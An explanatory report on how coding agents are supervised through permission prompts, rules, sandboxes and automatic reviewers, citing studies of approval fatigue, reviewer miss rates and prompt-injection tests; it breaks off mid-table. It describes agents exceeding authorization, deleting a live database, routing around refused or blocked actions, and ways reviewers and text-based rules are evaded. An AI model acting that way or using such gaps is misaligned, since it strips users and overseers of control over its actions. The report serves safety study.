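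Sometimes the right answer depends on what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so only someone who knew how the agent had made the file would refuse.

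### Why a high approval rate proves little

Claude Code users approve nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of them, and Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97% in August 2026. The rise may only reflect different users or commands. Anthropic thinks the 97% figure suggests that many people approve by reflex, although it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

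When dangerous commands are rare, a reviewer who misses most of them can have nearly the same approval rate as one who catches them all. Suppose that 2 in every 1,000 commands are dangerous. A perfect reviewer refuses only those two and approves 99.8% of commands. A reviewer who catches only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and refuses nothing else, approves 99.97%.

Real users refuse more commands than either of these reviewers. At a 97% approval rate, they refuse 30 commands in 1,000, at least 28 of which must be harmless. Developers might refuse a harmless command because the agent has misunderstood the task or because they prefer to do that step another way. The table adds such refusals to both reviewers' figures.

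| Reviewer | Dangerous commands refused, of 2 | Harmless commands refused, of 998 | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect, refuses nothing else | 2 | 0 | 99.8% |
| Catches 13.6%, refuses nothing else | 0.27 | 0 | 99.97% |
| Perfect, also refuses unwanted steps | 2 | 28 | 97% |
| Catches 13.6%, also refuses unwanted steps | 0.27 | 29.73 | 97% |

The last two reviewers have the same approval rate, but one stops seven times as many dangerous commands. The figure of 2 in 1,000 is invented, but the problem arises whenever dangerous commands are rare.

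Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. A plan covers many decisions in ordinary language, so users have more to disagree with, and rejecting one may simply be a way of asking for a revision. The difference in rejection rates therefore doesn't measure how much more carefully users read plans, but it does show that they readily say no when they have something they can assess.

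### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous command and published the experiment with the August figures. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so an approval did no damage.

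The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a model that allows or blocks actions in place of a person, blocked it in 937 of the same cases, or 89%, including 800 in which the tester had approved it. The testers refused only 6 commands that the reviewer had allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands and missed 110.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after answering 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people rather than tracking the same person through a session. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked through them faster from the start, and Anthropic did not report whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared.

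Testers who had seen few prompts still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so weariness with prompts cannot explain most of the mistaken approvals. Some testers may not have understood the command, and others may not have cared what it did.

The testers had little reason to be careful, because they would lose nothing by wiping a practice environment. A developer on the job could lose a week of colleagues' work. Knowing that they were being evaluated might have made testers more careful, or just more eager to finish the coding task. The experiment also reported results only for dangerous commands, so a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. A fair comparison also needs the rate of false alarms, which Anthropic measured separately and on different actions.

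Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it sells the product and published the experiment to justify making the automatic reviewer the default. A gap of 75 percentage points is too large to be explained by a slightly favourable choice of commands, but the 13.6% figure may not apply to people protecting systems they depend on. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review an agent's high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. That advice makes sense only if people check much more carefully when the stakes are obvious, which the experiment did not test.

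Some evidence comes from outside the company. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. The agent sometimes went beyond what the user had authorized, and in most of those cases a person had explicitly approved the action.

### What careful code reviewers let through

Wu and colleagues surveyed developers about their own work, so the results are self-reported. The most common safeguard, used by 63%, was requiring approval or a warning before risky actions. Yet 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Across the seven types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools.

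Developers who reviewed an agent's code carefully were not much more careful about approving its actions. Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference small enough to be chance. However, developers who inspected the changed lines were less likely to approve four types of action without close review, including reading secrets and running destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that changed lines give a developer something concrete to check before approving.

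The 61% is easy to overinterpret because it includes developers who approve just one of the seven types of action without close review. A developer who studies every deletion but approves web searches without looking is included, and may be using their time well. Wu and colleagues treat approval without close review as a habit, not a mistake. The figures for individual types of action are more worrying. About one developer in five often lets an agent read secrets without looking closely at the request.

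Developers who knew about the risks tended to be less careful. Of the 147 who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or concerning practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users could have both heard of more incidents and approved more actions. The 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported approving six of the seven types of action more freely than other developers did.

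Wu and colleagues suggest that these developers rely on watching the agent and interrupting it. Approving requests freely could also be what makes developers more likely to have an incident of their own to report. A survey taken at one point in time cannot distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the survey gives little support to the idea that warning developers about incidents will make them read prompts.

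### What people read, skim and refuse

Salerno and colleagues looked more closely at how people handle permission requests. Between June and August 2026 they interviewed 18 software practitioners, found mostly through their professional network, usually for 30 to 45 minutes each. They based a survey on the recurring answers and circulated it through industry contacts, Reddit and other social media. Of the 115 people whose responses they kept, 107 went on to the questions about permissions. All of them were unpaid volunteers, so people with strong views on agents may be overrepresented.

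Of the 107 respondents, 47.7% said they read requests carefully. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and some reported shortcuts: 33.6% skim, 31.8% check which file the request names, 25.2% look mainly at the command or title, and 20.6% approve by default. In a separate question, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions. The difference suggests that these answers depend considerably on the wording of the question, and they are better evidence of what people intend than of what they do.

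In the survey, 76.6% of respondents said they look more closely at a request when the agent asks to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when the request is unexpected. The survey also covered what makes people more or less willing to approve a request.

| Response | Kind of request | Share |
|---|---|---|
| More likely to grant | Read-only access | 98.1% |
| More likely to grant | Any action in an isolated environment | 82.2% |
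| More likely to grant | Access with clear limits | 81.3% |
| Less likely to grant | Deleting files | 69.2% |
| Less likely to grant | An action that does not fit the task | 67.3% |
| Would never grant | Access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Would never grant | Access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| Would never grant | Administrator rights | 56.1% |
| Would never grant | Deletion | 23.4% |

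The second row may help explain why Anthropic's testers approved so much, since they were working in an isolated environment.

These rules are sensible, but a person can apply them only to what the prompt shows. Someone who never allows deletion will refuse `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, but may approve a Python script that deletes the same files. Read-only access is also less safe than its near-universal acceptance implies, because it can include opening a file of passwords, and nobody can take back a password once it has leaked. Zhong and colleagues classified 207 of their reports as confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, and leaked secrets made up 17% of the operations they identified in those cases.

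The effect of refusing a request can also be uncertain. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex while debugging. Codex eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee could not tell whether its new method respected the earlier refusals. A refusal normally blocks one action, and the agent then looks for another way to reach the goal. If the shop's developer refuses a command because nobody should touch the shared database, giving the agent that reason is safer than just pressing "no".

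A third of respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful about requests over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the requests were all similar: "So after that, I stopped caring." Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of being faster. Salerno and colleagues conclude that a long run of approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline. Software that learns from past approvals could therefore get the user's preferences wrong.

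### Repeated warnings

The interviewee who stopped caring was describing habituation, which starts early in laboratory tests. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains as they repeatedly viewed security warnings. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply after only the second exposure and kept falling, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *How We Become Habituated to Security Warnings on Computers* (2015).

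People may decide just as well with less brain activity, since a familiar warning takes less effort to recognise. Vance and colleagues measured the decisions themselves in their three-week phone experiment. They built an app store and asked students to install and rank three apps from it each weekday on their own Android phones. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students to reject any app that requested any of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or charging their credit card, and tested them on the list before they started. They also told the students that the store was independent and might contain dangerous apps, although the researchers controlled it and had checked the apps.

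The 102 students who stayed in the study saw an average of fewer than five warnings a day, and more than a third of the warnings included a forbidden permission. They rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start and 64% three weeks later. The students knew exactly what to look for and saw it often, but a developer answering dozens of prompts a day has no list of what to reject.

The experiment also tested a remedy. Some students always saw the same warning design, while the others saw one that kept changing in colour, layout or animation. Rejections fell from 87% to 55% with the fixed design, but only to 76% with the changing one. Changing the appearance prevented about two-thirds of the decline, which is good evidence that much of it was due to habituation. The rest may have other causes. For instance, students who installed a risky app saw nothing bad happen, and could reasonably have concluded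 that the warnings did not matter.

Vance and colleagues also review a 2013 experiment that resembles the swapped prompt in Anthropic's study. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed people the same dialog box many times in quick succession and then changed what it said. Only 14% noticed the change immediately.

Habituation can spread from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings*, which reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging study, found that people who get used to ordinary notifications also respond less to security warnings, even though they can tell the two apart. The effect was smaller when the warnings looked different from the notifications or took a different action to dismiss. Coding agents often show a request to list a folder's files in the same box, with the same buttons, as a request to delete a database.

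### Rare dangers

Rarity also makes things easier to miss. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mostly in visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage. When fewer than about one image in ten contains a target, untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners too.

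People are most likely to miss the rarest targets. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) examined a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found those 30 items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. If only 2 in 1,000 commands are dangerous, they are almost as rare as those 30 items.

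Eye-tracking and response times help explain why people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes how people who rarely find anything inspect fewer objects and give up sooner. They also become more willing to answer that nothing is there, so they miss more targets but raise fewer false alarms. This is a reasonable response to experience, since that answer is nearly always correct.

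The finding about inspecting fewer objects may not apply to reading commands, because a knife in a suitcase may be hidden under a laptop, while a one-line command is in plain view. The shift in expectations probably does apply. After hundreds of harmless requests, a developer who reads an odd-looking command is likely to assume there is a good reason for it.

Rarity and habituation need different remedies. A prompt that changes colour may win back a developer's attention, but dangerous commands remain just as rare, so the developer still expects the next command to be safe. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of improving searches for rare targets, such as pairing searchers or forcing them to slow down. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done raised detection, and it also produced more false alarms. Teams can try something similar by planting, among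 the real requests, test requests that look dangerous but are harmless.

### Whether better prompts help

Reading a permission prompt carefully helps little if the prompt leaves out important information. Hossain and colleagues tested whether people decide better when they see more information. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each person reviewed 12 requests from an agent handling email, documents or purchasing. Six requests were harmless, and six would have broken a restriction the user had set.

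The interfaces gave progressively more help:

- **Conventional prompt:** a short description of the action.
- **Exact action:** the same, plus details such as which file would go to whom.
- **Chronological log:** all of that, plus the user's original instruction and a list of everything the agent had done.
- **Consequence view:** the same facts as the log, with the relevant ones joined in a statement above the buttons.

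In the invoice example, the consequence view shows that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. It does not flag this as a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the action with the instruction to send only totals.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision | Workload score (higher is more demanding) |
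|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds | 27.3 |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds | 31.6 |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds | 44.3 |
| Consequence view | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds | 43.0 |

Unsafe approvals fell by more than half from the first interface to the last. Approvals of harmless requests fell by only about six percentage points, so people were not just refusing more of everything. Most of the improvement came from the extra facts. The benefit of arranging those facts in the consequence view is less certain. After adjustment, Hossain and colleagues estimate that this view reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps, the log and the consequence view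 each had 7 unsafe approvals out of 30.

Reviewing was easier for the volunteers than for a working developer, because it was their only job and half of the requests were unsafe. Those with the conventional prompt refused 45% of unsafe requests, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6%. Unsafe requests are harder to catch when they are rare, which could explain some of the gap, but the people, tasks and commands also differed. The same prompts would probably do worse in ordinary use, where people would also get used to them.

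Summaries can also mislead reviewers. The volunteers saw accurate summaries, but in practice a program has to work out the consequence. When Hossain and colleagues tested their program separately, it detected 107 of 120 violations. A reviewer who relies on the summary may approve a violation the program missed, with more confidence than they would have without it, which would be automation bias.

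Another approach is to request permission for a specific effect just before it happens. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, the part of a computer that stores and retrieves files, that can do this. The developer can let `cargo build` start without judging it in advance. If anything in the build tries to read the login key, the system pauses that access and prompts the developer to allow or deny it. Most developers could answer correctly without knowing anything about the package. The method covers only files, so it would not help with a request to send an email or make a purchase.

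Better prompts also take longer to answer. At the median speeds in Hossain and colleagues' study, 100 decisions a day would take about 27 minutes with the conventional prompt and 55 minutes with the consequence view. A developer who had to do that every day would probably start skimming the prompts or turn them off. Ten decisions a day would take less than six minutes with either prompt.

Reducing the number of prompts could also make dangerous requests a larger share of those that remain. If a filter removed 900 of the 998 harmless requests in the earlier example, the two dangerous ones would be 2 in 100 instead of 2 in 1,000. But if it also removed one of the dangerous requests, the developer would have no chance to refuse it. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from simulations in which each prompt makes the next approval more likely. The best policy depended on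 how strong the researchers assumed this fatigue to be, and asking less often helped only when the remaining prompts were the ones that mattered.

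## Replacing repeated approvals with rules, sandboxes and automatic reviewers

A developer who wants fewer approval prompts can write standing rules that settle some requests in advance, run the agent in a sandbox that limits what it can reach, let an automatic reviewer answer in their place, or turn the checks off. Many products combine these options. Of the 21 agent products that Wang and colleagues examined, 16 let people limit which files, services or networks the agent could reach, and 14 let them write rules for its behaviour.

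| Method | What it stops | Upkeep | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Commands whose wording someone anticipated | Adding and narrowing rules as the work changes | Another command can have the same effect |
| Sandbox | Damage outside its boundary, whatever the command | Opening access for each new need | Everything inside the boundary stays exposed |
| Automatic reviewer | Actions it recognises as harmful or unrequested | Listing trusted services and stating limits | It can't apply limits nobody told it about |
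| No checks | Almost nothing | None | Mistakes take effect at once |

### Allow, ask and deny rules

A rule matches the text of an action. In Claude Code, an allow rule for `npm test` lets that command run without a prompt, an ask rule for `git push` always produces a prompt, and a deny rule blocks whatever it matches. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes* documentation, deny rules apply in every mode, even the one that skips nearly all other checks.

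An instruction typed to the agent is a much weaker safeguard. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of file misuse, and in 56 of them the agent failed to follow explicit instructions. Sometimes the agent ignored the instruction, and sometimes the product had dropped it from the model's working text when condensing a long session.

A rule applies only to the wording of a command, and many commands can have the same effect. To prevent deletion, a developer would have to block `rm`, `unlink`, the delete option of `find`, Python's delete function and many others. Zhong and colleagues found 52 reports in which a filter misjudged a command because it checked the command's text rather than its effect. In another 77, a rule covered the product's built-in tools but not the command line. For example, an agent blocked from opening a file with the built-in reader could still print it with a shell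 command.

Allow rules can also let through more than the developer intended. In the online shop, a rule allowing `npm test` would let the tests empty the shared database. A rule that allows every command beginning with `python` is far broader, because a Python program can do almost anything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reported that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had such a rule. One user had permanently allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex with no checks.

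Narrow rules are safer, but each new tool or script triggers another approval prompt until someone writes a rule for it. Having a model write the rules doesn't solve this yet. Wang and colleagues cite a system whose generated rules covered about 71% of the constraints needed.

### Rules written by people outside software

People can write rules for email or shopping in ordinary words, such as "ask before spending money". In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether such rules protect people who do not work in software. In August 2026, 113 participants supervised a simulated day in which an agent handled email, an airport trip and tidying up afterwards. The agent proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's stated goals and seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

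Yan compared three ways of giving permission. The first group approved or refused every action. For the second, a model approved eight harmless actions and sent the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information.

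| Who decided | People | Prompts per person | Overreach approved when asked | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person, every time | 34 | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| A model, then the person | 44 | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| The person's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

After adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action, and 14.5 points less than those with the model. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The result for the group with the model is also weak evidence about a model that makes the final decision, because people made the final decision on every case of overreach.

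The rules usually left the decision to the participants, who chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 245 times the agent overreached in this group, "allow" rules let 15 through, "never" rules blocked 31, and 199 led to prompts. The weaker protection came from how people answered those prompts, approving 133 of them. Had they approved only 40.3%, as the first group did, they would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than that group.

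Yan's experiment can't show why the people who set rules approved so much more. They approved each of the seven actions more often than the other groups did, so no single tempting offer explains the difference. They also felt no less in control. Setting the rules may have made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk.

Broad categories made it hard to commit to a firmer rule, because a "never" rule on spending would have blocked the airport ride that the task required. With private information, every action was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked nothing the task required. Yet only 10 of 35 people chose it, though they did not know in advance what the agent would do.

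Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. All 31 people whose rules triggered a prompt about phoning the airport to confirm the flight approved the call, and some may have wanted it. The participants' own money and messages were not at risk. Yan assigned some later recruits only to the rules group, which weakens the random comparison, but the gap with the first group was larger, at 25 points, among people recruited earlier.

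Writing rules reduced the number of approval prompts but did not reliably save time. The average total was 129 seconds with rules, including setup, compared with 142 seconds when approving everything. The saving would probably grow over weeks of use, because people write the rules only once.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits what a command can reach while it runs, so nobody has to predict what the command will do by reading it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes Codex's default as a sandbox enforced by the computer's operating system. The agent normally works only on files in the project folder, and network access is off.

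If the sandbox in the online shop has no connection to the shared database, the test script cannot empty that database, even if nobody notices the dangerous line. However, tests that need a database will fail. The developer can set up a disposable copy, which takes work, or open the connection, which brings the danger back.

Most of a coding agent's work can be done inside a sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues reported that in a snapshot of Codex use at OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox, so only the other 720 would have required an approval prompt. The proportion depends on the task and on how people set up the sandbox.

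Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports of sandboxes that did not fit the work, including some that blocked tests, builds or access to a graphics processor. When a command fails in the sandbox, products often offer to run it again outside, and repeated offers push people to turn the sandbox off. Of the six coding agents whose defaults the team compared, only Codex and Cursor turned the sandbox on by default, and both allowed failed commands to be rerun outside it.

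A sandbox also doesn't protect what is inside it, so the agent can still delete project files or leak a password stored among them. Its value depends on which systems it keeps the agent out of. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a live database, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a configuration that let the agent write to live systems during development work.

### Running with no checks

Claude Code's least restricted mode is called "bypass permissions", and Codex has a similar mode called Full Access. Users often call this kind of mode "YOLO mode". The agent never waits for approval, and the user has nothing to maintain except any deny rules they have kept.

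Zhong and colleagues studied 290 reports, 80 of which involved users who had approved everything automatically. This count doesn't give the risk of working this way, because nobody knows how many such sessions ended without trouble. Across all the reports of actual harm or demonstrated attacks with known outcomes, 40% involved data or secrets that nobody could recover.

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* advises against skipping permission prompts outside isolated environments. On a temporary machine with a copy of the code, no passwords and no connection to other systems, the worst likely result is a ruined copy. Prompts would add little there because the sandbox already limits the damage.

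### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Many developers want the freedom of running without checks on a machine that does hold things they care about. Anthropic built auto mode for them, with its automatic reviewer answering in the user's place. According to Anthropic's documentation and its account of the design, each action goes through these steps:

1. **The user's rules.** Deny rules block, ask rules produce a prompt, and narrow allow rules let the action run. Claude Code sets aside very broad allow rules, such as one for every Python command, until the user leaves auto mode.
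2. **Actions that skip review.** Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project folder, since developers can inspect and undo those edits through the project's version history. The first time the agent reads a file outside that folder, the user gets a prompt.
3. **The fast filter.** Everything else, chiefly shell commands and contact with outside services, goes to the reviewer. It first gives a one-word answer without reasoning, under instructions to lean towards blocking.
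4. **The second judgment.** If the filter flags the action, the reviewer considers the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides.
5. **The response to a block.** The agent receives the reason and can look for a safer route. After 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action in question.

In one example that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work in a project's version history). The agent listed the branches on the team's server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them.

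Listing the branches changes nothing, so auto mode would allow it. The deletion would go to the reviewer, where the fast filter should flag it as destructive. The reviewer must then make a second judgment about whether the user authorised this particular deletion. The request named no branches and did not mention the server, so the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Auto mode is designed to block the command. The agent can then ask what the user meant.

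A general permission to delete branches would not clear such a block, according to Anthropic's documentation. The user has to specify what the agent may do, for instance by listing the branches it can delete from the server.

The reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's instruction file. Claude Code leaves out the agent's own explanations so that they cannot sway the reviewer toward approval. It also leaves out the results of tool calls, so that hostile text on a web page or in a file cannot reach the reviewer. As a result, the reviewer lacks some context. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks job 123 from a list, the reviewer cannot check whose job that is.

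Auto mode needs upkeep too. By default, Anthropic treats only the project folder and its linked code repositories as trusted, so the reviewer blocks ordinary work with a company's other services until someone adds them to the settings. The defaults also change. Anthropic originally described the reviewer as blocking code pushed directly to a project's main branch. The current documentation lists such pushes as allowed, although the reviewer still checks their contents.

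### What the error rates mean in practice

Anthropic published results for the filter alone and for both steps together. A false alarm is a harmless action that the reviewer blocks, and a miss is a dangerous action that it allows.

| Test | Fast filter alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff's agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real cases of overreach | 6.6% | 17% |
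| Misses on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Suppose the reviewer checks 10,000 actions, 10 of which are overreach. This rate is invented, because nobody has published how common overreach is among reviewed actions.

- Needless blocks: 9,990 × 0.4% = about 40
- Correct blocks: 10 × 83% = about 8
- Misses: 10 × 17% = about 2

The reviewer rarely blocks a harmless action, but harmless actions are so much more common than harmful ones that only about one block in six is correct. The fast filter alone would make about 849 needless blocks and 9 correct ones. Adding the second judgment prevents roughly 800 of the needless blocks but lets through one more action that should have been blocked.

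After a needless block, the agent usually has to retry, but this takes none of the user's time. The two misses could do much more harm, depending on what they are.

The 17% is the less certain figure because it represents about 9 misses out of 52. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also measured these rates with an older model as the reviewer.

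In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of permission. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the reviewer would treat this as consent to overwrite the branch's history on the server. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix worth its side effects.

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what the reviewer replaces. The reviewer is a large improvement on having no checks, and probably on the habits of people like Anthropic's testers, who refused 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. But Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who studies every request.

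### How Codex's Auto-review differs

In OpenAI's equivalent, Codex works freely inside a sandbox, and when an action needs to cross the sandbox's boundary, a separate reviewing agent answers the request in place of the user. *Auto-review*, the feature's documentation, calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the boundary does not change.

In the snapshot of 10,000 actions, the reviewer handled the 720 that crossed the boundary, approving 713 and denying 7. Codex found a safer route after 4 of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. Trębacz and colleagues estimate that stops fell overall by a factor of roughly 200.

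Codex's reviewer also gets more information than Claude Code's. It receives some tool call results and can run its own read-only checks, though it rarely does. This helps it work out what a command would affect, but also exposes it to any hostile text in those results. Codex ends the turn after 3 denials in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews. A user can approve one denied action for a single retry, but the reviewer checks it again.

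OpenAI reported that the reviewer denied 90.3% of test cases of overreach and missed 9.7%. This miss rate is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because the two companies used different cases and OpenAI's were synthetic. The reviewer also approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. This shows that it seldom blocks requests users would approve, but it is weaker evidence of accuracy, because users approve some requests they should refuse.

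Neither reviewer checks everything. Codex's never sees what happens inside the sandbox, and Claude Code's never sees ordinary edits in the project folder.

### Independent tests

Outside researchers, using tasks designed to be hard, have found much higher miss rates than the companies did. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services or clear out old files and branches. Each request made the general aim clear but left its exact limits vague. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went too far.

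Part of the problem was that 36.8% of actions that changed something were file edits in the project folder, which skip review. For example, when the usual clean-up command was unavailable, the agent edited the file that recorded the items. Of the actions it did check, the reviewer missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues say this does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the work was so different.

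In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (November 2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues used the same 128 requests on three products.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

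The reviewers blocked authorised and out-of-scope actions at rates too similar to tell apart statistically. These figures are not a sound basis for ranking the products, because each reviewer judged only the actions its own agent proposed.

The misses were mostly due to unstated limits. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a limit that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, for example, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files. The answer key allowed it to delete only that user's files, but the request didn't say so. No reviewer could have known these limits, however capable its model, and switching to stronger models did not reliably help. The user might have known them, which is the advantage a person has over an automatic reviewer.

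Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the limits, such as whose files the agent could delete. When the reviewers judged the same 132 actions again, their miss rates fell from between 67% and 92% to between 8% and 26%, and the reviewers also blocked fewer authorised actions. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the limits stated, none of them proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The limits that a developer writes into a plan therefore guide the agent and give the reviewer something to enforce.

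The improvement would probably be smaller in practice. The researchers took their sentences from the answer key, so the sentences were complete and correct, while a real user will forget some limits.

Some errors remained even then. Codex's reviewer rates permission and risk separately, and it approved 16 actions it had rated as poorly authorised because it judged their risk to be only medium. Missing context caused other errors. In a separate test across several models, reviewers that had the limits but not the results of earlier tool calls missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations, because the command contained only a job number. Reviewers that also had those results missed 4%. The difference suggests how much accuracy Claude Code may lose by withholding these results from its reviewer, though the test did not measure how well withholding them protects against hostile text.

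Stated limits would not help with the shop's test script, because the danger is in a file that the command runs. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Caper, built for such cases. Caper saves a copy of the agent's environment, runs the command with the network disconnected, and gives a reviewing model a short report of which files changed and what the command tried to contact. If the reviewer rejects the command, Caper restores the saved copy.

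The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command ran a tool that deleted or overwrote a protected file. Harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems, including Claude Code's auto mode. Caper blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. The comparison favours Caper because the researchers designed the tasks to show the weakness it addresses and ran auto mode with another company's models. Caper also cannot undo changes outside its saved environment, such as changes to the shop's shared database. With the network disconnected, however, the reviewer would receive evidence that the script had tried to reach the database before any harm was done.

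### Results under deliberate attack

An attacker can plant instructions in a web page or file that an agent reads. Anthropic commissioned the testing firm Trajectory Labs to try 72 such scenarios ten times each in July 2026. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. The success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's Auto-review was 5.83%.

These figures reflect the agents more than the reviewers. Without any checks, attacks succeeded on average 0.09% of the time against the Claude models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto mode therefore had very few successful attacks to prevent, while Auto-review prevented more than two-thirds of those against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon afterwards. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) welcomed the 0% result but wanted more independent confirmation.

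Apollo Research, an AI safety company, separately tested the reviewer itself by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Auto mode's reviewer missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Apollo had shared some of these attacks with Anthropic, but the reviewer also improved on a set that Anthropic never saw.

### The comparison of flagged sessions

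Anthropic has published only one comparison of harm in real use under manual approval and auto mode, covering sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share data, and Anthropic's safety systems had flagged them for review. A model scored each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant harm comparable to deleting records from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

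It is tempting to conclude that auto mode cuts serious harm by more than half, but the percentages apply only to flagged sessions. Anthropic did not publish how many sessions of each kind its systems flagged. In this invented example, auto mode has the lower share of harmful sessions among those flagged and the higher rate overall:

| | All sessions | Flagged | Harmful, among flagged | Harmful per 100,000 sessions |
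|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | 100,000 | 1,000 | 6.3% | 63 |
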